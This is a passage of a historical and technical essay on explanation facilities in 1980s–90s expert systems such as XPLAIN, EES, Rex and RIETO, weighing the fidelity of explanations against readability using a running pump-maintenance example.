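Swartout and others at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute extended XPLAIN's approach in a framework called Explainable Expert Systems (EES). In *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris criticizes ordinary expert systems for mixing facts, methods and terminology in the same rules. EES stores these separately. Its program writer uses the definitions of terms to derive the solver, and its communicator can use the same definitions to explain a term.

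The principles in EES are written as plans. Each plan describes the goals it can achieve and lists the steps for achieving them in order. If the writer finds no plan for a goal, it uses the definitions and facts in the domain model to restate the goal in terms that some plan covers, and it records the restatement.

Paris illustrates this with the Program Enhancement Advisor, which recommends improvements to Common Lisp programs. Suppose the goal is to make a program easier to maintain. A general plan improves any characteristic of a program by applying the transformations that enhance that characteristic. The writer inserts "maintainability" into this plan but has no plan for applying these transformations as a group. It first divides them into local ones, which the adviser can check by looking at a single expression, and distributed ones, which require looking in several places. It then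 substitutes a definition from the domain model, which says that a transformation enhances maintainability if the new construct has a more general use than the old one. Finally, it splits the local group into individual transformations, for which it has plans.

One of these replaces the command SETQ, which assigns a value to a simple variable, with SETF, which can also assign values to other kinds of storage locations. A conventional program would contain only the rule "replace SETQ with SETF". In Paris's sample dialogue, a user who receives this recommendation asks why and learns that the replacement makes the program easier to maintain. When the user asks why again, the communicator retrieves the definition and the difference between the two commands.

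A programmer might also want to know why commands with a more general use make a program easier to maintain, but the chain doesn't extend that far, because the domain model contains this connection only as a definition. Paris acknowledges in a footnote that some readers may not accept that the replacement improves maintainability, and replies that it is then critical for them to see the rationale. This is fair, because the rationale lets users find the assumption and reject it, which the bare rule would not. But the most questionable step in a complete and faithful derivation can still be one that the builder assumed without justifying it.

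### Fidelity and the other requirements

This work led to what Moore and Paris call fidelity, the requirement that explanations come from the solver's own knowledge. This requirement excludes canned text and designs such as Rex, in which a second problem solver builds the explanation from its own knowledge. Paris claims that because EES always generates explanations from the underlying knowledge bases, they are "always guaranteed to be accurate" and reflect any change to the system.

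Moore and Paris wanted a good deal more from an explanation facility than accuracy. It should:

- draw on definitions, facts, problem-solving methods and the record of the run, as the question demands
- produce coherent text that follows the patterns people use
- answer follow-up questions
- have more than one strategy for answering a question
- take account of the user's knowledge and goals, the problem at hand and the earlier conversation
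- accept new types of question without much rebuilding
- work in different subjects
- learn new strategies from experience with users.

A text planner, which chose and arranged the content of each answer, was the group's means of meeting many of these demands.

Some of the requirements conflict. According to Moore and Paris, a framework that is portable across many subjects can include only general explanation strategies, but some subjects will probably need strategies of their own. The group had reused a considerable number of strategies across several systems, which Moore and Paris called promising. They also describe a trade-off in planning text. A program can revise a whole explanation before showing any of it, which allows a more polished result, or it can plan as it goes and adapt to the user's reactions.

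Moore and Paris's definitions of fidelity and sensitivity to the user imply that the two can conflict, though they don't discuss this. Suppose a patient has high calcium and low potassium, and the digitalis adviser reduces the dose for each. A communicator that assumes the physician already knows about the potassium might explain only that the dose is lower because calcium is high. That explanation comes directly from the knowledge the solver used. But if the assumption is wrong, the physician may correct the calcium and expect the adviser to recommend a full dose, when it will still recommend a reduced one. An explanation can therefore be faithful in Moore and Paris's sense and still mislead because of what it leaves out.

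Learning from users creates a similar risk. If the communicator adopts the strategies after which users stop asking questions, it may come to favour explanations that satisfy users over ones that would help them find a mistake, even though every sentence could still come from the solver's knowledge.

### Deriving the pump's age limit

In a design like XPLAIN, the pump adviser's builders would start with the facts behind the five-year limit. They would record in the domain model that cleaning an impeller tends to use up spare parts and that the store keeps parts for each pump for five years. They would also write a domain principle to recommend a repair only if the store probably still has the parts the repair is likely to need, and replacement otherwise.

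To advise on an obstructed impeller, the writer would apply this principle to cleaning. It would look up how long the store keeps parts, which is five years, put that figure into an age test, and produce rules 2 and 3. The solver would run as before, but for the seven-year-old pump the communicator could now give both the age test and the policy behind it.

This also allows a new version of the counterfactual test. The tester changes the store's policy in the domain model to ten years and runs the writer again. If the policy is the reason for the limit, the new program should recommend cleaning a seven-year-old pump. In the original adviser, the sentence about the store could only be canned text, so changing it would not change the advice.

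The derived program still doesn't search the inventory, because the writer produced a test of age instead. But if the store extends its policy and nobody updates the domain model, the bad advice will at least come with the outdated fact that led to it, which the mechanic can check.

### Where the guarantee breaks

Explanations are guaranteed to match the program only while the running code is what the writer derived from the recorded knowledge. Suppose a technician hears about the new ten-year policy and changes the five to a ten in the finished rules. The program now recommends cleaning the seven-year-old pump. The refinement structure still contains a derivation of the five-year limit, so an explanation that draws on it will give a reason for a test that no longer exists. Swartout rejected canned text because of this same fault, and it returns whenever people can edit the code without going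 through the writer.

Optimisation can make an explanation false even if it never changes the advice. If a later process merges the pump rules, the stored derivation will still include the finding of an obstruction, which the program no longer records. The reason for the five-year limit would still hold, but an account of the steps the solver took would be false. A builder could prevent this by having the writer perform the optimisation and record it as a further refinement. XPLAIN didn't attempt that. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* lists optimisation among the automatic programming problems the project set aside, along with choosing between implementations and recovering from refinements that fail.

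The choice between implementations matters for explanation too. The pump principle could have led to an age test or to a search of the store's inventory. If the writer has only one method available, the record will show that it produced an age test but will contain no comparison with the alternative. A mechanic who asks why the program doesn't check the inventory will then get no answer. The reason may be that the builders had no access to the inventory, but they would have had to record that separately. Paris calls capturing a system's complete rationale a daunting task, and EES recorded only the aspects that the group considered important for good explanations.

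The system also relies on ordinary code that the design history does not record. The writer is a hand-written program, and EES ran the solver with an interpreter written in LISP. If a fault in the interpreter made it skip a step, the design history would not contain the fault. EES also kept an execution trace, which could help a builder notice the missing step.

So "always guaranteed to be accurate" is too strong. The design does remove one common source of error, the separate text that people forget to update. It also lets builders enforce a rule of changing the knowledge and then deriving the program again.

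### What the derivation costs

This is a lot of work for a rule such as "replace SETQ with SETF". The builders of the Program Enhancement Advisor needed the writer itself, and they also had to define simple and generalised variables, describe what each command does, define what it means to enhance maintainability, and write plans general enough for the writer to use. For the pump adviser, somebody would have to describe the store, its parts and its policy before the program could compare seven with five.

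The group replied that the same work makes a system easier to maintain. In a conventional expert system, one fact may affect many rules, and a person who changes the fact has to find them all. In EES, according to Paris, that person changes the fact or principle once, in a high-level language, and the program writer derives the new system automatically. Users can also read explanations to check the knowledge and see the effect of a change. Swartout had made a similar case for reuse. Most of his principles for anticipating sensitivity to digitalis would work for any drug, given a different domain model, and much of the domain model for adjusting doses also served for detecting toxic effects.

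The argument is sound in principle. In the pump example, one change to the store's policy would update every rule that depends on it, and the explanations as well. But Paris supports the claim by describing the architecture and gives no measurements of how long maintenance took or how many errors it introduced. XPLAIN re-created major portions of one existing adviser. Paris describes the systems her group built with EES as "demonstration-size", among them prototypes for diagnosing faults in local computer networks and for assisting cardiologists in intensive care. This evidence doesn't show whether the effort saved in maintenance would exceed the extra initial effort in a large program that many people revise over several years.

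The approach is also of little use to someone who owns an expert system that already works. If its builders wrote the rules by hand, there is no derivation to consult, and the owner would have to rebuild the program from stated facts and principles, as Swartout did with much of the digitalis adviser.

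## A second problem solver that builds the explanation, 1988 to 1995

XPLAIN and EES explained an answer using only knowledge that had gone into building the solver. Another group of researchers dropped that restriction. *The line of reasoning versus the line of explanation*, a 1988 workshop paper by Paris, Wick and Thompson, contrasted the inferences that lead a solver to its answer with the inferences a user reads. Wick and Thompson then built Rex, a prototype whose communicator works out its own route from the facts of the case to the solver's conclusion.

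In *Reconstructive Explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1989) argued that existing explanation facilities offered little more than a trace, which suited the engineers who maintain a program far better than the people who use it. XPLAIN also recorded the program's design history, but this did not fully answer the complaint. Wick later called XPLAIN's explanations excellent but thought their information best suited the knowledge engineer, who builds and maintains the knowledge base.

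A communicator like Rex's can't guarantee the fidelity that Moore and Paris later required, because it may find a line of reasoning that the solver never used.

### Why an explanation might take another route

Southwick compared kinds of explanation using the example of a car repair program that concludes a clogged fuel filter caused an engine to die. An explanation based on the trace is that the user reported a spluttering engine, which may mean a faulty filter. An explanation based on a causal model is that the clogged filter stops petrol from reaching the carburettor, so the engine fails.

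The causal account reverses the order of the trace, as in the bilirubin example from Wallis and Shortliffe's prototype. It also gives the driver something to check, namely whether petrol is reaching the carburettor.

Barzilay and colleagues described Rex as leaving the expert system unchanged and using a separate process to construct a causal chain after the system reaches its conclusion. This would suit the owner of a working program with hand-written rules, for whom EES was of little use.

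The split also gives the solver's builders more freedom to choose methods that are hard to explain. Wick suggested that if a reasoning strategy is too complicated for a user, the communicator could substitute a more understandable one when it explains the solution. The user, however, would then be reading about a method that the solver had not used.

### How Rex builds its explanation

Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, describe the process in outline:

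1. The expert system solves the case and produces a set of clues about its reasoning.
2. A filter selects the clues that will go to the communicator, taking the restrictions of the problem into account.
3. The communicator searches its own knowledge of the subject for concepts that justify those clues.
4. Another module translates the result into English.

The knowledge in the third step consists mainly of causal relations, and Rex stores it separately from the solver's rules. The communicator uses this knowledge to find a path from the input data to a conclusion it already has.

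For the pump adviser, the communicator's knowledge base might contain these facts:

- An obstructed impeller lowers the outlet pressure, raises the motor current and strains the bearings.
- Old bearings that have been under strain rarely last long after a cleaning.
- A high current overheats the motor, and an old motor that has overheated rarely lasts long.
- The store keeps parts for five years, and a repair without parts is impractical.
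- A pump that will soon fail, or that nobody can repair, needs replacing.

The solver has advised replacing the seven-year-old pump. Working back from "replace", the communicator finds that either imminent failure or a lack of parts would justify the advice. The pump's age and the obstruction point to failing bearings, its age and the high current point to a failing motor, and its age alone means that the store has no parts. All three paths connect the data to the right conclusion. A search that prefers physical causes and uses as many readings as possible would choose the bearings, although the rule actually exists because the store has no parts for a pump that old.

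The filter can narrow the choice. Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, noted that Rex allows different degrees of coupling between the trace and the explanation, to suit different audiences. In the pump example, the coupling could work like this:

| Clues that reach the communicator | Explanations that remain possible |
|---|---|
| The conclusion, "replace" | Failing bearings, a failing motor or a lack of parts |
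| The conclusion and the finding of an obstruction | Failing bearings or a lack of parts for clearing the obstruction |
| The conclusion, the obstruction and the comparison of seven with five | An account that includes the five-year limit, with either bearings or parts as the reason for it |

A mechanic might get an explanation built from the first set of clues, and a maintainer one built from the last. Tighter coupling makes the communicator follow the steps the solver took, but even the last set does not specify the reason for the limit.

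The table also shows that a user would need to know which parts of such an explanation came from the solver and which the communicator added. Wick described reconstruction as finding "plausible connections" between observed elements of the solver's reasoning, and the communicator supplies those connections. If one paragraph presents both without distinguishing them, the mechanic can't tell that the program found an obstruction but never considered the bearings.

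This fits poorly with the definition of explanation that Kühn and Birk quote from Wick and Thompson's 1992 paper. On that definition, explaining means taking in how a system processed its information and describing that processing. Kühn and Birk thought the definition captured trace-based explanation well but was misleading for reconstruction. They were right about reconstruction, because the account of the bearings may be a good argument for replacing a pump but does not describe how the pump adviser works.

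### How much of the solver's work to keep

Southwick distinguishes explaining an observation from explaining how someone reasoned. If a dog comes in soaking wet, we might infer that it is raining. This is abduction, an inference from an observation to a hypothesis that would account for it, and Southwick calls the leap from a small amount of data risky. The dog may have jumped into a pond. A communicator that receives only the case data and the answer faces a similar risk when it describes how the solver reached that answer, although somebody has usually kept a record of the solver's reasoning that it could read.

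In *An Architecture for Rule Based System Explanation*, Fennel and Johannes agreed with Wick and Thompson that the tree of steps in an explanation need not match the whole reasoning process, but they wanted it to give at least a "feeling" for the structure of the problem and the solver's search strategy. For the pump adviser, the explanation might have to show that the program first looks for a fault and then chooses between repair and replacement, whatever else it adds. This compromise is sensible, but it is hard to test whether an explanation gives such a "feeling".

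Fennel and Johannes also understood Wick and Thompson to require that the communicator be able to solve the original problem itself, but did not require this themselves. This ability is useful for more than explanation. A communicator that works on the case without seeing the solver's answer might reach a different one, which would warn the user. This is much less likely if the communicator can only search for paths to a given answer.

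Fennel and Johannes preferred to collect reasons at the start, by writing "IF, THEN, BECAUSE" rules. They thought the first recorded interviews with specialists often contain better material for explanation than for problem solving. Rule 2 of the pump adviser would then end with "because the store keeps parts for five years", and no search would be needed. Like other canned text, the reason could still go out of date.

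### The comparison with human experts

Much of the case for reconstruction is based on how people explain their solutions. In Lacave and Díez's summary of the argument, people who describe how they solved a problem leave out some steps and sometimes add arguments they didn't use. Wick's explanation was that experts forget many details of what they did, so they combine what they remember with related knowledge, for example from textbooks. He suggested that this freedom may partly explain the high quality of human explanations.

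Experimental psychology gives a reason to be wary of the comparison. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether position had affected their choice, nearly all said it had not.

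Nisbett and Wilson argued that people who explain their own behaviour often don't observe the process that produced it. Instead, they infer a plausible cause. Their reports are therefore accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and tend to be wrong otherwise.

A loosely coupled communicator works in much the same way, so it should succeed and fail in similar cases. If a solver diagnoses faults for the reasons given in textbooks, a communicator with the same textbook knowledge will often describe the solver's reasoning correctly. But the age limit in the pump adviser came from a stockroom policy. Nothing about pumps suggests that policy, so a communicator that searches for a plausible reason for the limit will probably miss it.

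The stocking study doesn't show that experts generally misreport their reasoning, because choosing between identical stockings gives people little to remember. An engineer who has spent an afternoon on a fault may have notes and measurements. Clancey's interviews with physicians are closer to the situation in expert systems. The physicians often couldn't justify the rules they followed, and the reasons they did give could be medically sound but misrepresent how they had decided.

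Human experts reconstruct their reasoning because they no longer have the details, but an expert system can keep a trace of its reasoning. Human practice supports omitting steps from that trace, reordering the rest and adding background, but gives little support for replacing a recorded step with an invented one. The "high quality" of human explanations doesn't show that such replacement is justified either, because a listener can find an explanation clear and helpful without knowing whether the expert reasoned that way.

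### Testing a reconstructed explanation

The solver recommends replacing the seven-year-old pump even when the bearings are new, so an explanation that cites failing bearings still does not pass the counterfactual test.

The result looks different if the tester also reruns the communicator. The path through the bearings no longer works, so the communicator finds another and explains that the store has no parts for a pump this old. The tester then adds a box of spare parts to the case. The solver still recommends replacement, and the communicator finds the path through the overheated motor.

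Each of these explanations supports its own answer, so a tester who only checks that explanation and answer agree in each case will find nothing wrong, however many cases he tries. To find the problem, he has to check what the first explanation implies about the second case. If failing bearings were the reason for the advice, new bearings should have changed it.

The solver applied rule 2 in all three cases, but the communicator gave three different reasons. The change in reasons is a warning sign that a tester can notice without examining the solver. Consistent reasons, however, are only weak evidence that the explanations are accurate. A communicator with knowledge only of bearings would wrongly cite them for every old pump with an obstruction.

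What-if questions show the same weakness. If the mechanic asks what the program would advise for a pump with new bearings, and the communicator answers from its own knowledge, it may tell him to clean the impeller. That could be good advice about the pump but a false prediction of what the program would recommend.

The communicator may eventually run out of paths. If the bearings are new, the parts are in stock and the motor is sound, nothing in its knowledge base justifies replacing the pump. Reporting that it found no justification would help the mechanic more than any of the three explanations, because it would give him a reason to question the advice.

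### RIETO and the lathe plans

Kühn and Birk, at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, built RIETO, a tool that can report such a failure. It explains production plans for a lathe, which rotates a piece of material against a cutting tool. In their example, the plan is to make a drive shaft from a cylinder in seven cuts. For each cut, the plan specifies the tool, its path and settings such as the cutting speed, depth and feed (how far the tool advances with each rotation).

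The right settings depend on factors such as the material, the required precision and the cost of worn tools, and knowledge about them is scattered among textbooks, old cases and specialists. The group therefore asked an expert to explain an existing plan, using passages from a textbook and his own experience. They stored the passages and his remarks as text and gradually turned many of them into formal rules. Each rule kept a link to the text behind it and to its source, and some also had a link to a reason. One rule limits the speed and feed for rough cuts in cast iron, and its attached reason is high tool wear.

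The word "integrated" in the paper's title refers to this connection with knowledge gathering. RIETO reconstructs its explanations without using the trace, so it has no equivalent of MYCIN's HOW command, and it can explain a person's plan as easily as a program's.

When a user asks why a setting has a certain value, RIETO looks for a single rule to present. It applies four criteria in turn:

1. The rule's conclusion must concern the setting in question, even if it recommends a different value.
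2. The rule's conditions must hold for this workpiece and this machine.
3. The rule's recommendation must agree with the plan.
4. Among the rules that remain, RIETO prefers the one most specific to the case.

The third criterion covers everything the rule recommends. For example, a rule might recommend a speed below 800 and a feed below 0.8, while the plan has a speed of 500 and a feed of 1. A user who asks only about the speed might take this rule as support for it. RIETO rejects the rule because the feed is too high. Otherwise, the explanation would support the plan's speed but contradict its feed.

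In Kühn and Birk's sample session, the user selects the insert, the part of the tool that does the cutting, and asks why its size is 15. RIETO prints a rule that recommends a square insert of that size for cuts with a medium chip section. The user asks why the rule holds, then where it comes from, and receives the title of a basic textbook on lathes. MYCIN's trace could give a rule's number but not its source in the literature.

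If some rules apply to the case but none of them agrees with the plan, RIETO reports that it can't justify the setting and lists the values those rules recommend. Users can also propose a value of their own and ask "why not?". Let *P* be the set of applicable rules that agree with the plan and *A* the set that agree with the user's alternative. RIETO does one of the following:

- If *P* is empty and *A* is not, it tells the user that the alternative is better.
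- If *A* is empty and *P* is not, it presents the most specific rules in favour of the plan.
- If both contain rules, it presents those that favour only the plan (*P* \ *A*), those that favour only the alternative (*A* \ *P*) and those that fit either (*P* ∩ *A*).

The system answers an "info" question by listing every applicable rule about the setting, so the user can see how much knowledge the system has.

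### Whether reconstruction deceives the user

Because RIETO may present rules that the solver didn't use, the user has no guarantee that the solver applied a given rule to this plan or will apply it to the next one. Kühn and Birk raised this objection to their own design. They accepted it for developers, who need the trace to verify that the solver uses its knowledge correctly, but rejected it for users, who mainly want to know whether the plan is any good.

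Kühn and Birk compare three solutions. *S*<sub>O</sub> is the one that works best in practice, *S*<sub>P</sub> is the solver's, and *S*<sub>E</sub> is the one for which the explanation tool has the most convincing arguments. The user suffers if either *S*<sub>P</sub> or *S*<sub>E</sub> is far from *S*<sub>O</sub>. Whether *S*<sub>P</sub> and *S*<sub>E</sub> are close matters less. They thought it reasonable to assume that *S*<sub>E</sub> is better than *S*<sub>P</sub>, because RIETO can apply all the relevant knowledge to one setting, while the solver probably had to ignore some of it to find a plan at all.

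This is a good argument for a second opinion. A machinist who will run a plan only once, and can look up the textbook, may care little about how a program chose the cutting speed. But the assumption that *S*<sub>E</sub> is better needs evidence. Settings affect one another, so the best-supported speed may not work well with the best-supported feed, and balancing them is part of the solver's job. Kühn and Birk gave a sample session but no trial in which machinists judged plans with and without RIETO.

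The claim that RIETO avoids bias towards the solver's plan is also doubtful. RIETO's designers acknowledge that the third criterion introduces a bias towards the given solution. If nine applicable rules contradict a setting and one supports it, a "why" question returns only the supporting rule. Users see the other nine only if they ask "info" or propose an alternative, and someone who trusts the plan has little reason to do either.

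In the pump adviser, whether the mechanic sees a conflict between rules can depend on the question he asks. Suppose the store now keeps parts for ten years, and somebody adds a rule to clean an obstructed impeller whenever the store has parts but forgets to remove rule 2. The solver finds rule 2 first and recommends replacing the seven-year-old pump. If the mechanic asks why, a tool like RIETO, working from the same knowledge base, would also find rule 2, since the rule applies and agrees with the advice. If he asks "why not clean it?", the tool presents both rules, and he can see the conflict.

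A trace of the solver's steps would show only rule 2 in either case, so a reconstructed explanation can include information that the trace omits. The program could show this information without presenting it as the solver's reasoning, by stating that it used rule 2 and then listing, under a separate heading, what else the knowledge base contains about old pumps.

Without that separation, the harm can extend to later cases. A mechanic who reads that his pump needs replacing because of its bearings will reasonably expect the program to take bearings into account. When it later recommends cleaning a three-year-old pump, he may not check the bearings himself. The first explanation may have led him to a good decision about one pump, but it may also have led him to rely on the program to consider bearings, which it can't do.

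### Explanations that feed back into the solver

In 1994 Wick argued for a closer connection between explaining and solving. Participants at workshops in 1988 and 1990 had heatedly debated whether explanation is a primary task of an expert system, on the same level as solving the problem. Wick reported that by 1993 most participants thought it was. He kept reconstruction but wanted the solver to use its results.

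In the traditional arrangement, the communicator explains after the solver finishes. Wick described a closer arrangement, in which the solver requests explanations while it is still reasoning, for instance to simulate the effects of different decisions before choosing one. In the closest arrangement, an explanation can make the solver change its strategy. For example, a user working on a problem with the program might explain something about the situation that leads the program to switch approaches.

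Wick proposed having a reconstructive routine work out how a hypothesis might have arisen. If several problem-solving methods supported the hypothesis, the solver could become significantly more confident in it. The duplicated reasoning that Barzilay and colleagues counted against Rex would then be an advantage.

How much confidence the solver should gain depends on how often the routine also finds support for wrong hypotheses. Suppose 80% of the solver's hypotheses are right, and the routine finds a supporting path for 95% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Among the hypotheses with support, the share that are right is

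0.80 × 0.95 / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20) = 0.95.

That is a substantial improvement on 80%. But a routine that starts from the hypothesis and searches for a justification, as the pump communicator did, may find one for almost any hypothesis. If it succeeds for 90% of the wrong hypotheses, the share rises only to about 81%. The extra confidence is justified only if the routine often fails when the solver is wrong.

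Wick was most enthusiastic about explanations that reveal something the solver had missed. People describing a work problem to a colleague sometimes notice a point they had overlooked. A communicator restricted to the solver's trace can't do this because it has only what the solver already considered, but a reconstructive one can bring in new facts. Wick thought this might be especially useful for rules a program had learned from experience, since trying to justify them might reveal exceptions the learning system had missed.

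For example, a program might learn from maintenance records that the company replaces obstructed pumps after five years. A communicator justifying this rule could find that it depends on the availability of spare parts, and that a pump whose parts are still in stock is therefore an exception. If the solver then revised its advice for that pump, its reasoning would now include spare parts, and an explanation that mentioned them could be faithful.

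This would take more work to build than Rex. Part of Rex's appeal was that the expert system could stay unchanged, whereas a solver that acts on explanations must be able to request them, interpret them and revise its conclusions. Wick presented these arrangements as possibilities and did not describe a working program. If someone built one, a tester would still have to check that the solver used what it received. The tester could change the communicator's finding, for instance to report an empty shelf, and see whether the solver's advice changed.

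## Building the communicator and testing it on users, 1988 to 1999

Even when a communicator has a good reason for the advice, whether from the solver's design history or its own knowledge, it still has to explain that reason in a way the particular user can follow. A sentence about an obstructed impeller doesn't help a mechanic who doesn't know what an impeller is, and it wastes the time of one who found the obstruction himself.

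### What a communicator has to keep track of

Johnson and Johnson (1992), in *Explanation Facilities and Interactive Systems*, studied how people explain things by using questionnaires and watching experts help novices carry out tasks. The explainers first tried to establish what the listener already knew. They then explained the key terms to complete novices, and tried to find and fill the gaps in other listeners' knowledge. Most of the explanations in the observed sessions simply provided information. Only 17% described a causal mechanism, and these came mainly at the end of a task.

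To adapt its explanations to the user, a program needs a user model, which records what the user knows and is trying to achieve, and a dialogue history, which records the conversation so far. The solver usually needs neither. In practice, user models were crude. Lacave and Díez found that most explanation methods assumed a single hypothetical user. Programs that did have a user model often used a scale of two or three levels, such as novice and expert, and users generally had to place themselves on it.

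The communicator also needs a way to order a text. Some earlier programs used schemas, which are fixed patterns for texts such as the description of an object. Paris accepted that schemas produce coherent text but objected that they don't represent what each part of the text is supposed to achieve. If the user replies that he doesn't understand, the program can't work out which part failed or what to try instead.

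### One exchange with the EES text planner

The group behind EES, which derived its solvers from recorded principles, built a text planner that keeps this information. According to Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, the planner records its goals in the conversation, the plans it used to achieve them and any assumptions it made. Paris follows the planner through a conversation with the Program Enhancement Advisor. The user has asked for a program that is easier to maintain, and the solver's recommendation is to replace the command SETQ with SETF.

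1. The solver posts a discourse goal, which describes the state that the text should bring about. Here, the user should adopt the goal of making the replacement.
2. The planner searches its library for a strategy that has this effect. The strategy it finds has one essential part, which is to recommend the replacement. It also has two optional parts, to persuade the user and to make sure he is able to do it. The planner skips the optional parts and prints a one-sentence recommendation.
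3. The user types "Why?" The program interprets this as a need for persuasion and posts that as the next discourse goal.
4. The strategy for persuading requires a goal that the replacement serves and that the user shares. The planner finds six candidates in the design history, ranging from applying this particular replacement to enhancing the program as a whole. Because of what the user asked for, it can safely attribute two of them to him, enhancing the program and enhancing its maintainability. It chooses maintainability because that is the more specific.
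5. It prints that it is trying to enhance maintainability by applying transformations that do so, and that this replacement is one of them. It then stores the plan for this answer as a tree, in which each piece of text hangs from the goal it serves.

When the user types "Why?" again, the planner needs the tree to interpret the question. The user might be asking why this replacement helps maintainability, why the program relies on transformations, or why maintainability is a goal at all. MYCIN's WHY would have moved up to the next goal. The EES planner instead looks up its last statement in the tree, that the replacement enhances maintainability, and treats the question as being about that statement. It answers with the definition from the domain model and the difference between the two commands.

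The answer contains the term "generalized variable". The user asks what that is, gets a definition and types "Huh?" The planner finds in its history that it has just tried a definition, so it switches to giving examples.

Moore and Paris give another explanation of the same recommendation, in which the planner persuades the user straight away. The planner contrasts the two commands and then defines "generalized variable" because, according to the user model, this user doesn't know the term. In a further refinement, the system described in *Generating Interactive Explanations* plans content and dialogue at separate levels, so that a user can interrupt an explanation and the program can respond and then resume.

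All of this makes an explanation easier to follow, but little of it bears on whether the explanation is faithful. The planner's strategies are defined by their effect on the user, such as persuading him. In the exchange above, the answer matches the solver because the planner took its reasons from the design history and domain model. If somebody connected the same planner to a separate store of facts about pumps, it could plan an equally coherent text about worn bearings and answer "Huh?" with an example of one. Other groups used or built on the planner. Paris lists a German project that based a planner for multimedia presentations on it, and several tutoring systems at the University of Pittsburgh.

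The tree records why the program wrote each sentence. A builder who wants to know why the solver gave the advice still has to consult the design history and the trace.

### Separate knowledge for separate people

Moore and Paris hoped to reuse most of their strategies across subjects. In 1991 Kittredge, Korelsky and Rambow argued that a program also needs domain communication knowledge, or knowledge of how people communicate in a particular field. A convention that maintenance reports identify a pump by its site before naming the fault would be domain communication knowledge, whereas knowing that a reason can follow a recommendation is general communication knowledge.

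Korelsky and Rambow were also among the researchers who, with Barzilay, published the 1998 design that gives the communicator its own model of the subject. Barzilay and colleagues sort knowledge by what it is used for and who is responsible for it:

| Kind of knowledge | Who encodes it | Example from the pump adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning domain knowledge, which the solver needs | The domain expert, with a knowledge engineer who builds the expert system | Rules 1 to 3 |
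| Communication domain knowledge, which covers the subject as people discuss it | A communication engineer | Faults, repairs and spare parts, and how they are related |
| Domain communication knowledge, which covers how to explain things in this field | The communication engineer | Identify the pump by its site, then name the fault |

Barzilay and colleagues thought both earlier designs gave work to the wrong people. EES required the builder of an expert system to state its knowledge more abstractly than the reasoning seemed to need, and they observed that developers had been slow to do this. Because Rex repeated the reasoning, the person responsible for explanation had to reproduce much of the domain expert's work.

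#### What passes between the parts

Their own program, the Security Assistant, recommends ways to protect computer systems. It first looks for a defence that directly prevents a given kind of damage. If no single defence is complete, it works out which attacks could cause the damage and what makes those attacks possible, then looks for defences against those conditions. For instance, an intruder could use a text editor to alter a company's database, and the company can't disable every editor. But the intruder needs illegal access first, so a defence against illegal access also protects the database.

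While the solver reasons, additional rules copy its findings into a network called the content representation graph, which the communicator works from. In the paper's example, the graph contains a site called Ramstein, a data file, a defence and several kinds of attack and damage, connected by relations such as "prevents" and "enables".

The communicator can write two texts from it. The screen version is a single sentence stating that Ramstein requires a certain class of security measures, with links to questions such as what damage they prevent. The printed version gives the whole chain: the measures prevent illegal logins, which may enable illegal access, which may enable someone to modify the file directly, which may lead to the substitution of its data.

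The communication engineer controls the selection by giving each relation one of two levels of importance and specifying the order in which relations appear. She also records which relations depend on others. For example, the fact that a defence prevents an attack should appear only if the text also mentions that the attack causes damage.

The graph omits some of the solver's knowledge. For example, the solver has a relation linking an asset, a location and a likely method of attack, but the communication model has no equivalent. This is deliberate, because Barzilay and colleagues built the model from a small collection of examples of how an expert would explain the program's reasoning to non-experts.

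#### The pump adviser with a communication engineer

To apply this to the pump adviser, the builders would first have the specialist write sample explanations, such as "Replace the pump. Its impeller is obstructed, and the store no longer keeps parts for a pump of this age." The communication engineer would extract the concepts from the samples and note how the specialist arranged them. She, the specialist and the knowledge engineer would then agree on how the solver's terms correspond to these concepts. Finally, the knowledge engineer would add a rule that puts "no parts in store" into the graph whenever rule 2 recommends replacement.

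The communication engineer doesn't need to know how the inference engine works, although she does have to understand pumps well enough to explain them.

The explanation is more tightly connected to the solver than one from Rex, because the reason about spare parts enters the graph only if rule 2 has fired. The communicator can't shift its explanation from the bearings to the motor when the facts change. But the connection is weaker than in EES. Suppose the company decides to replace obstructed pumps after three years because newer models use less electricity, and a technician changes the five in rule 2 to a three. The program now recommends replacing a four-year-old pump, and the communicator reports that the store has no parts for it, even though it does. The added rule has gone out of date just as canned text would. The communication engineer is unlikely to notice, since the design doesn't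 require her to read the solver's rules.

Barzilay and colleagues also acknowledge that their design suits explanations of finished advice but doesn't lend itself readily to answering "Why are you asking?", because the communication model isn't meant to follow the solver's reasoning. In 1973, MYCIN had answered that question by printing the rule it was applying.

Their complaint about the burden of EES is convincing, but the 1998 design also requires a good deal of work, as well as a specialist whom many projects would have had to hire. In 2004, Lacave and Díez judged that most expert systems at the time gave poorer explanations than MYCIN had.

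### When the user's reply changes the answer

In the EES conversation, the user's replies change the explanation but never the recommendation. *Cooperative problem solving and explanation* (Karsenty and Brézillon, 1995) argues that this arrangement is wrong. Explanation, in its view, is part of solving a problem together, so a system should let it affect the reasoning.

Karsenty and Brézillon studied recordings from two aerospace projects in which an engineer who chose materials and measurements worked with a draughtsman who chose shapes. The recordings covered two meetings of about 90 minutes and eleven of 10 to 20 minutes. The researchers classified each utterance as either carrying the task forward or explaining something, and found that explanations made up 31.5% of the words.

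Some of these explanations changed the design. At one point the draughtsman objects to a proposal, for a reason involving a flat surface and a distance of 50 mm. The engineer replies that, given the angle, a different part gets in the way. The draughtsman realises that the bracket he was worried about no longer matters, and they agree to measure from the other part instead. He had to explain his objection before either of them could see that he had misunderstood the problem.

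Similarly, the mechanic might read that he should replace the pump because the store has no spare parts, and reply that he has kept a box of them. A colleague would then tell him to clean the impeller instead. A communicator that only produces text at the end can rephrase the reason or define "spare part", but it can't change the advice. To do that, according to Karsenty and Brézillon, a system has to take in the new information, work out its consequences in the knowledge base and perhaps ask for more.

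This is a strong objection to a communicator that never returns control to the solver, but a weaker one to having two components, since the communicator could pass the mechanic's reply back and the solver could run again. Making the solver use that reply would be harder. The pump adviser has no rule about boxes of parts, so running it again would produce the same advice.

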